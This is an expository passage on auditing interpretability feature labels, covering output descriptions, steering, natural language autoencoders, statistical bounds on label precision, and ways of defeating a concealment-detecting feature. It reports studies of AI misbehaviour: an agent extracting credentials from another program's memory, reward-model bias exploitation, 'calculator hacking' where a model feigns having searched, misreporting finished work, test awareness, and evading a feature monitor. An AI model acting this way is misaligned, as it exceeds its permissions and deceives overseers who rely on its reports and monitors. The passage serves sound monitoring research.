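A label based on activating examples describes what turns a feature on, but an auditor often also wants to know what the feature does next. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, studied two ways to describe this. The first, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's direction d by the matrix U that the model uses to turn activations into scores for output tokens:

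w = U · LayerNorm(d).

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step. The highest entries of w correspond to the tokens the feature promotes most, and the lowest to those it suppresses most. An explainer turns these tokens into a description. This method uses no text beyond the model's vocabulary. The second method, TokenChange, amplifies the feature while the model processes 32 random prompts and records which output scores change most.

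One feature fires mainly on text about competition in business and finance, but it promotes words about war. This combination suggests that it helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Both the input and the output matter here, because an auditor with only the input label would see a harmless business feature, while one with only the output description might worry about violence.

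The researchers compared the input labels and VocabProj descriptions of 100 SAE features by hand. They judged 41% of the pairs similar. In 23%, the two descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. In another 23%, the VocabProj description was more general, and the remaining 13% had no clear relation. The researchers compared only descriptions that had passed both an input test and an output test, so disagreement may be more common among labels in general.

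In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature and two random features, then asked a language model which of the three resulting sets of outputs matched the description. Random guessing would score 33%. On one group of Gemma 2 SAEs, labels based on activating examples scored 49% and VocabProj descriptions scored 57%. Labels based on activating examples usually did better on the input test, and combining both kinds of information generally gave the best results.

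Output descriptions can also help find triggers for features that never fire in a corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 such features from Gemma 2 2B and wrote possible triggers using each feature's output description and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. These activated 62% of the silent features in the residual stream (the activations that pass from layer to layer) but only 9.1% of those in another part of the network. Most successful prompts were just a start marker and one token. Such a prompt proves that a feature can fire but gives little evidence about when it would fire in an agent's work.

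If words such as "deleted" and "erased" were at the top of the list for the invented feature, the auditor would have a reason to test ordinary deletions, even if every stored example were about crime. Words about secrecy would be harder to interpret, since a feature that promotes them could still fire on routine clean-up. VocabProj also works less well in early layers, and neither method can easily describe a feature for something that isn't a word, such as a position in the text.

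### Steering and its limits

Researchers often check a label by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activations or fixing the feature at a chosen value. If amplifying a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature makes the model talk about the bridge, the label seems right. Ronge and colleagues point out that researchers depend heavily on this check because automatic labels are unreliable. When they used Llama 3.1 to try to reproduce Anthropic's results, steering worked in some cases, but its effects depended on the layer, the steering strength and the context.

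Anthropic tested the "unsafe and risky code" feature in Claude Mythos Preview on a session in which the model lacked the credentials to sign a code change and tried to extract them from another program's memory. Amplifying the feature suppressed the search for credentials and led to refusals. Steering against it also suppressed the search, but the model then worked on the task by ordinary means. An auditor who counted only credential searches would see the same effect in both directions and miss the difference in what the model did instead.

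In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification reduced it. Anthropic supports its view that the feature also carries a negative judgement of the act by reporting that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But the cosine similarity was only 0.13 for the top three, and a name such as "warnings about unsafe code" would predict the refusals at least as well.

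Naming a direction after its effect can also produce a wrong label. Anthropic found that steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely, apparently because the model deliberated less before acting. Someone who knew only this effect might have labelled those directions "recklessness".

If amplifying the invented feature made the agent delete more files, the result would fit the labels "hiding evidence", "routine file clean-up" and "removal of traces" equally well. The auditor would learn more by setting the feature to zero just before a routine deletion. If the agent then didn't delete the file, and suppressing random features of similar strength didn't prevent the deletion, the feature would appear to influence routine clean-up, which the label "hiding evidence" does not cover. If nothing changed, the label could still be right or wrong, because a feature can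 respond to something without causing the next action.

FADE's faithfulness measure uses the best result across several intervention strengths, so it can give a feature a good score even if other strengths have the opposite effect. An auditor should therefore look at the results for each strength and read the outputs.

### A second reading from natural language autoencoders

Activation verbalizers offer a second description that doesn't require a search for each feature's examples. The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns the activations h at one token into a description z, and the reconstructor turns z back into an estimate ĥ(z). Training reduces the average of

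‖h − ĥ(z)‖².

The descriptions preserved enough information to explain 60% to 80% of the variance in activations. They can't replace a feature label, because they describe everything the verbalizer finds at a token rather than the meaning of one feature, but they can cast doubt on it. If the "hiding evidence" feature fires and the descriptions mention only temporary files and an instruction to delete them, the auditor has reason to question the label there.

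The method still depends on a choice of text. About 95% of the training text for the Claude autoencoders resembled pretraining data, and the rest came from transcripts of earlier Claude models. Before the main training, both parts learned from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same training procedure for Qwen3-8B, an open model, with activations from FineWeb, a web corpus. An auditor who uses such a verbalizer on agent transcripts has to check how well it works on them, because similar text may have been rare in its training.

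Verbalizers also produce false details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one produced the false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about the text, which further training did not reduce. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specifics, and when they recurred across several tokens. The researchers could check only claims about the text, so the reliability of claims about the model's reasoning is less certain.

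Some evidence suggests that verbalizers can describe things their training text doesn't cover. One audit used a model trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that graded its answers. The verbalizer was an autoencoder whose training corpus contained none of the documents that had taught the model about these biases. Its descriptions still mentioned the biases, and auditing agents with access to it could identify the cause of the model's behavior. An SAE trained without those documents did not reliably help the agents. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the documents.

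Critics question whether good reconstruction implies a good description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev built a similar system whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev regarded this mostly as confirmation that the reconstruction cycle worked, and simple linear classifiers were better at classifying the same activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses another objection, that a verbalizer may just rewrite nearby text. A description of "deleting a log before review" adds little if the transcript already contains those words.

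Controlled changes to the input offer better evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, the descriptions generally mentioned a test less often. Steering towards or away from awareness of being tested also changed the descriptions in the expected direction. Even *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critical paper, accepts that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use.

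Fine-tuning adds another uncertainty, since auditors often receive a fine-tuned copy of the model that a verbalizer was trained on. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens* tests this with 12 models that researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Verbalizers for the original models named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead described the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, and recovered the secret word for most of their models.

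The minimal pairs written for the invented feature can also test a verbalizer. Its descriptions at the deletion command should mention concealment in the first version and not in the second. If it describes both as an attempt to avoid detection, the auditor should discount that phrase when it appears in the real transcripts. Each description takes about 500 tokens to generate. Describing one token in each of the 1,809 flagged segments would therefore take about 900,000 tokens, but describing every token in all 100,000 segments would be impractical.

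## Estimating a label's reliability when the deployment distribution is unknown

Minimal pairs can expose a wrong label, but they can't show how often the label is wrong in use. That rate depends on the mix of text that reaches the model, while the mix in the minimal pairs is chosen by the auditor. The earlier calculation for the invented feature assumed that agent segments make up 20% of the traffic. An outside auditor usually has only a rough idea of this share, and sometimes none.

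### Shares of traffic and shares of firings

For each stratum h, let Wₕ be its share of the traffic, fₕ the share of its items on which the feature fires, and pₕ the label's precision there. The overall precision is

P = Σₕ Wₕ fₕ pₕ / Σₕ Wₕ fₕ.

The auditor can estimate fₕ and pₕ from samples of each stratum, but not Wₕ. For the label "hiding evidence", f is 0.0909% and p is 99% on web text, while f is 1.809% and p is 0.5% on agent segments.

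If 200,000 of a million traffic items are agent segments, the feature fires 3,618 times on those segments, and 18 of those firings are on real concealment. It fires 727 times on the other 800,000 items, and 720 of those firings are on hiding evidence. The label is therefore right for 738 of 4,345 firings, or 17%. If 600,000 of the million items are agent segments, the label is right for 414 of 11,218 firings, or 3.7%.

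| Agent share of traffic | Agent share of firings | Overall precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 83% |
| 5% | 51% | 49% |
| 20% | 83% | 17% |
| 40% | 93% | 7.4% |
| 60% | 97% | 3.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 0.5% |

Weighting the two precisions by each source's share of the firings gives the correct overall precision, 17%. Weighting them by share of traffic wrongly gives 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 0.5%, or 79%. The results differ because the feature fires about 20 times as often on agent segments as on web text, so agent segments supply half the firings once they reach 5% of the traffic.

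An auditor who knows only that the agent share is between 20% and 60% can report that precision is between 3.7% and 17%. Computing precision at those two shares is enough because precision falls steadily as the agent share rises. With more than two strata, the highest and lowest precision occur at corners of the set of allowed weights, so the auditor can compute precision at each corner and report the extremes. With no information about the weights, the range is 0.5% to 99%, however many texts the auditor has read.

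### Text that nobody sampled

The range above assumes that every firing comes from one of the two sampled sources. The developer might count the feature's firings across all traffic and find that 30% come from something else, such as uploaded documents. If agent segments make up 20% of the remaining traffic, the label is right for 17% of the other firings. Let u be its unknown precision on the unsampled text. Then

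P = 0.7 × 17% + 0.3 × u.

Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, overall precision is between 12% and 42%. The range is 30 percentage points wide because 30% of the firings are missing from the sample. The economist Charles Manski proposed this kind of analysis in 1989. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains the general rule that, without assumptions about the missing data, the bound is as wide as the missing share.

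The label's reliability depends on the uploaded documents' share of the firings, which can be much larger than their share of traffic. If the feature fires on 10% of uploaded documents, they need to make up only 1.8% of traffic to supply 30% of the firings.

Bounds like these are often considered too wide to use. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried them in 1953 on surveys with missing answers but gave them up as too conservative. An auditor can narrow them by making an assumption. For example, if the label is right for at most half of the unsampled firings, the range shrinks to between 12% and 27%. If the auditor reports both ranges, readers who doubt the assumption can use the wider one.

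A better remedy is to sample the missing text. If the auditor reads 30 random firings from the uploaded documents and the label fits none of them, then u is below about 10% with 95% confidence, and the range for P becomes 12% to 15%. More readings from the web and the agent would not narrow the gap. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) makes the general point that such problems improve only with a different and better type of data.

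### Dividing a sample for the worst case

Neyman allocation, which *Probability Sampling Designs* (2016) traces to a paper of 1934, minimises the variance of an overall rate, but the auditor has to know the weights. Without them, one option is to prepare for the least favourable weights. The variance of the stratified estimate, Σₕ Wₕ² Sₕ² / nₕ, is largest when all the weight falls on a single stratum. The worst case is therefore the largest value of Sₕ²/nₕ. Moving samples to the stratum with the largest value lowers it, so the best division makes the values equal:

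nₕ = n × Sₕ² / Σₖ Sₖ².

In *Upper-Confidence-Bound Algorithms for Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Carpentier, Lazaric and colleagues (2015) derive this rule for estimating several averages equally well. In *A Complexity Measure for Active Learning in Multi-group Mean Estimation*, Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub (2026) point out that Sₕ²/nₕ is proportional to the squared width of a confidence interval. The rule therefore makes the widest interval for any stratum as narrow as possible.

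For the invented feature's firing rate, the variance S² is 0.00091 on web text and 0.0178 on agent segments, so under the worst-case rule about 5% of the sample should come from web text and 95% from agent segments. For traffic with 20% agent segments, Neyman allocation gives 47% web text and 53% agent segments. It multiplies each stratum's standard deviation by its share of traffic, while the worst-case rule uses the variance and ignores traffic shares. The agent stratum's variance is almost 20 times the web stratum's, but its standard deviation is only 4.4 times as large.

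The next table compares three ways to divide a sample of 10,000. The last three columns give the standard error of the overall firing rate in percentage points.

| Rule | Web | Agent | 20% agent traffic | 60% agent traffic | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman for 20% agent traffic | 4,749 | 5,251 | 0.051 | 0.112 | 0.184 |
| Neyman for 60% agent traffic | 1,310 | 8,690 | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.143 |
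| Worst case over all weights | 486 | 9,514 | 0.113 | 0.099 | 0.137 |

Preparing for every possible mix wastes samples if some mixes are implausible. An auditor who trusts the range of 20% to 60% can minimize the maximum error within that range by using Neyman allocation for 60%.

The worst-case rule gives a very different split for precision, which the auditor estimates by reading firings. The label's variance is 0.0098 on web firings and 0.0050 on agent firings, so two-thirds of the readings should come from the web. An auditor who wants both measures has to divide the runs and the readings separately.

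In practice the auditor doesn't know the variances either. A sample of 486 web excerpts has a 64% chance of containing no firings, in which case the estimated variance would be zero. Carpentier and colleagues handle this by calculating an upper limit on each stratum's variance, dividing it by the number of samples already taken from that stratum, and sampling next from the stratum with the largest result. Their simpler algorithm doesn't help much when firings are rare, because the margin it adds to the estimated variance is too large. After 5,000 samples from a stratum, the margin is about 0.14, eight times the agent stratum's variance, so the algorithm would divide the 10,000 samples almost equally. They also propose a version with a tighter margin for small variances.

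All three divisions reduce only sampling error. As agent traffic increases from 20% to 60%, the overall firing rate rises from 0.43% to 1.12%, a difference more than seven times the standard error of the best division for that range. To reduce the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the share of agent traffic, the auditor needs information about the traffic.

### What logged traffic can show about the weights

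Developers hold the logs and can summarise them without letting outsiders read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this. A language model extracts attributes of each conversation, such as its topic and language. Software groups similar conversations, and a model then names the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

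To check Clio's results, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. That is accurate enough to be useful, but not to determine a label's precision exactly. If the true agent share were 20% and all the errors went in one direction, the measured share could be as low as 14% or as high as 26%, which would put the estimated precision at 24% or 13%, respectively.

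Clio's published results are less useful to a safety auditor because they exclude business customers and, to protect privacy, groups with too few accounts or conversations. The excluded customers include everyone who uses the API, the interface through which other software calls the model, and much agent traffic probably arrives that way. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it drops the minimum group sizes and includes some API traffic, but only a few authorised staff can view those results. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent and isn't suited to finding rare behaviours.

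Public conversations could substitute for deployment data, but Tamkin and colleagues found large differences between public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M had more conversations that test a model's limits, while WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, had many requests for image-generation prompts. An auditor who weights each kind of text by its share of one of these collections would get a precise estimate of the label's reliability, but it may be wrong.

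Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested how well public chats predict rates of bad behaviour in deployment. They took about 100,000 WildChat conversations, had newer OpenAI models regenerate the last response, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour with those in real ChatGPT traffic. For three of the GPT-5 models, the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most connected to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work. They didn't study feature labels, but the result suggests that public chats are a poor guide to the stratum on which the invented label fails.

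A developer who can't share transcripts or summaries may still be willing to share one number, the feature's firing rate F over all traffic. With two strata and known firing rates, the agent share is

W = (F − f₁) / (f₂ − f₁),

where f₁ is the rate on web text and f₂ the rate on agent segments. If F is 0.78%, the agent share is 40% and the label's precision is 7.4%. This works only if every item belongs to one of the two strata and both rates are the same in deployment as in the samples. A third kind of text would add another unknown weight, and the auditor would need another number, such as the firing rate of a second feature.

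### Variation inside a stratum

The auditor draws up the strata, and an average within one of them can hide a group on which the label fails. If the label's precision in a stratum is p, its precision within a group that supplies a share α of the firings can be as low as

1 − (1 − p)/α,

or zero if this is negative. On the web corpus, p is 99%, so any group with 10% of the firings has a precision of at least 90%. A group with 1% of the firings could have a precision of zero, and the nine clean-up steps are exactly such a group.

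This limit assumes that all the errors could fall in one group, which may be unrealistic. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) give a more practical method in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*. The evaluator chooses attributes, estimates performance for each combination of them, and finds the worst average over all groups above a given size. For a label, the attributes might include the language, the tools available and the length of the session. The method can't detect variation in performance that is unrelated to the chosen attributes.

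It takes less work to start by reading the errors. A random sample of 200 web firings would include about two clean-up steps, which count as errors. An auditor who notices that both involve deleting temporary files can make such deletions a separate stratum and sample more of them.

A group can also have higher precision than its stratum. If all nine real cases of concealment in the transcripts came from sessions where the agent could edit its own logs, and the feature fired 90 times in those sessions, the label's precision there would be 10% instead of 0.5%. An auditor with limited time would benefit from reading those firings first.

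### Categories nobody thought of

Some kinds of text may be missing from the auditor's list altogether. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, indicates how much of a population they make up. If N₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in a random sample of n items, the share of the population that belongs to kinds not in the sample is about

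N₁ / n.

In a sample of n items, a kind with share q appears exactly once with probability nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing over all kinds and dividing by n gives Σ q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected total share of the kinds that a sample of n − 1 items would miss. That share is nearly the same for a sample of n items.

An auditor might sort 1,000 random items of traffic by task and find 12 tasks that appear only once. An estimated 1.2% of the traffic then belongs to tasks that the sample missed, but the estimate doesn't show what those tasks are or how the feature behaves on them. If the feature fired on 15% of that text and on 0.43% of the rest, the missed tasks would account for about 30% of all firings. It is therefore better to apply the estimate to a random sample of firings, which gives the share of firings that come from tasks the sample missed. That share is also the width of the bound on precision.

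The estimate also depends on how finely the auditor sorts the transcripts. If the categories are as broad as "agent work", hardly any will appear only once, and the estimate will be close to zero. If every transcript is its own category, the estimate is 100%. The categories need to be fine enough to separate uses where the label's reliability might differ, such as deleting a build log and deleting an audit log.

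The estimate also requires a random sample of the relevant population. Items from sources the auditor chose can't show how much traffic comes from other sources. Clio's published groups don't help, because its size limits remove the small groups that the estimate is based on.

### Traffic that changes

Even exact weights go out of date as traffic changes. If agents grow from 20% to 60% of a model's traffic over a year, the label's precision falls from 17% to 3.7%, with the model, the SAE and the agents' behaviour unchanged.

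*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence on how much such changes affect a model's behaviour. OpenAI researchers took conversations from an earlier model's deployment, had a new model write the next response, and used the results to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

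The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later found 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the simulation and the real system, such as in how tools responded. Without those differences, the largest error for any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

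This suggests that old traffic can predict new traffic fairly well over a few months of ordinary chat. But the typical misbehaviour rate varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, though updates to the system's instructions may explain some of that. Williams and colleagues describe their forecasts as conditional on the sampled traffic, and caution that their results are not evidence that the method is robust to a sudden change in the model's capabilities.

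Reporting each stratum separately keeps a label's results useful for longer, because anyone who later learns the new weights can put them into the formula for P without reading another transcript. A change within a stratum does require new readings. For example, if the agent gains a tool that deletes its own temporary files, the feature may fire on clean-up much less often. A change in the feature's overall firing rate is an easily measured warning of either kind of change, although the two could cancel out.

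### Test scenarios and real use

Auditors sometimes use staged scenarios to cover situations missing from their real transcripts. These scenarios can differ from real use in ways that the model represents. Anthropic suspected this had happened when features about fake content became more active on its misbehaviour tests. A concealment feature might fire on an obviously staged cover-up but not on a real one, or it might fire because the scenario resembles fiction.

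Williams and colleagues found that traditional tests are easy to recognise. They gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. When transcripts came from a model continuing real conversations, GPT-5.2 classified them as tests at rates much closer to the rate for real conversations.

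The same approach can work for agents if the tools respond realistically. In an experiment with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a language model simulated the tools, and GPT-5.4 tried to tell the real ending of a session from a simulated one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had little information. When the simulator also had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

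That result concerns text, and a transcript that one model classifies as real could still produce different activations in another model than a real transcript would. An auditor can check for this by comparing the feature's firing rate on real sessions with its rate on simulated continuations of the same sessions. Staged scenarios should form a separate stratum with zero weight in any estimate about deployment.

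### Estimating and forecasting rare events

Concealment occurs in only 1 in 10,000 of the invented agent's segments, and concealment that the feature misses occurs in only 1 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling is impractical at such low rates, but researchers have developed other methods for rare outputs of language models.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a small model would choose a particular next token on inputs from a specified distribution. The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The researchers measured these probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

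The most successful methods in the experiment used importance sampling. The researcher draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the rare output more common, then weights each occurrence of that output by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the input's probability under the original distribution. This is the same correction as inverse-probability weighting. Another method combined parts of the activations from different inputs to estimate how often the output would occur, without needing an input that produces it. It did worse than importance sampling but better than naive sampling. The experiment was far from testing an agent's behaviour, since the models had at most four layers, the input tokens were independent of one another, and each output was a single token.

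Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied larger models and more realistic behaviour, including instructions for making dangerous chemicals. For each query, they estimated the probability p that a response would show the behaviour, even if no sampled response had done so. They converted p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and found that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line at the top end. Fitting the line to the ten highest scores in a small test gives a forecast for a much larger number of queries. In an invented example where each extra unit of ψ is ten times rarer, and the riskiest of 1,000 queries has p = 0.07, the riskiest of 10,000 would have p of about 0.38.

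When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But they assumed that the test and deployment queries came from the same distribution. They changed only the number of queries, so their results don't show how accurate the forecasts would be if the distribution changed too.

Later work has made these estimates easier to compute and interpret. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a copy of the model towards unsafe answers, then corrects the estimate for the steering. With 500 samples, this can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that a given query gets an unsafe answer. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the best estimator depends on which errors matter more. Their own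 method often did best when overestimates and underestimates mattered equally. Wu and Hilton's method of combining activations, which tends to overestimate, could do better when underestimates mattered much more. An auditor estimating how much concealment a feature misses would probably prefer an overestimate.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to calculate the probability of extreme responses using only a model's responses. The researchers generate prompts from a distribution based on another model's token representations, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, and search near them in stages. If each stage keeps the top 10% of prompts, and 20% of the set reached after three stages produce the event, its probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. They applied this to extremely long or repetitive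 responses. The probabilities differed substantially between prompt distributions, and the researchers describe them as reference measures rather than estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

These methods could help an auditor estimate how often rare misses occur within a stratum, with a judge model deciding whether each transcript contains concealment. They don't give the stratum's weight, because each method starts from a known distribution or a fixed query.

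### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An average over traffic is the wrong measure of reliability when someone chooses inputs to avoid detection. The invented feature fires on 90% of concealment passages. If its misses depend on wording, a user who wants an agent to hide something can try different instructions until the feature does not fire. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% after ten attempts and 90% after 22. The user can then reuse the instructions that worked, which reduces the feature's sensitivity on that user's traffic to zero.

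The auditor therefore has to search for failures as an adversary would, by rewriting real cases of concealment and keeping the versions that activate the feature least. A single reliable way to conceal something without activating the feature shows that it can't serve as the only monitor. But the number of successes in this search doesn't measure the feature's failure rate. Eshra and colleagues note that red-teaming favours prompts that cause failures, so it can show where and how a model fails, but not how likely the failure is under ordinary prompts.

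A search that finds no failures is only limited evidence that a label is reliable, since a better search might find some. The auditor can report how many versions the search tried, who or what wrote them, and whether the writer could see the feature's activation. These results should appear alongside the estimates for ordinary traffic but remain separate, because a combined number would describe neither.

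### A statement that the sample supports

Suppose the auditor read 200 random firings from each source, and the label fitted 198 of the web firings and 1 of the agent firings. The auditor also read 3,000 random agent segments on which the feature did not fire, and found no concealment. The developer estimated the agent share at 20% to 60%, and found that 30% of all firings come from other kinds of text.

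To include sampling error, the auditor combines the lower confidence limits with 60% agent traffic, which gives a precision of 3%, and the upper limits with 20% agent traffic, which gives 19%. Adding the unsampled firings widens the range to between 0.7 × 3% and 0.7 × 19% + 30%, or about 2% to 43%. The auditor could then write:

We tested the label "hiding evidence" on 1,000,000 web excerpts, where the feature fired on 909, and on 100,000 segments of one agent's transcripts from March, where it fired on 1,809. We read 200 random firings from each source. The label was right for 198 of the web firings (95% confidence interval: 96.4% to 99.9%) and 1 of the agent firings (0.01% to 2.8%), so a firing in this agent's transcripts is weak evidence of concealment. The developer estimates that agent text makes up 20% to 60% of the traffic that these two sources represent, which means the label is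 right for between 3% and 19% of firings on that traffic. The remaining 30% of the feature's firings come from text that we did not sample, and including them widens the range to between 2% and 43%. Both ranges allow for sampling error in our readings with at least 90% confidence, but they treat the measured firing rates as exact and assume that the non-agent traffic resembles our web excerpts, which we could not check. We also read 3,000 random agent segments on which the feature did not fire and found no concealment, but up to about 100 of the 98,191 such segments could still contain it. We therefore cannot estimate what share of concealment the feature detects, or conclude that the agent never hides evidence. These results apply to the model version and agent that we tested, with the tools the agent had in March. We did not test inputs designed to avoid the feature, or whether the feature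 influences what the agent does.
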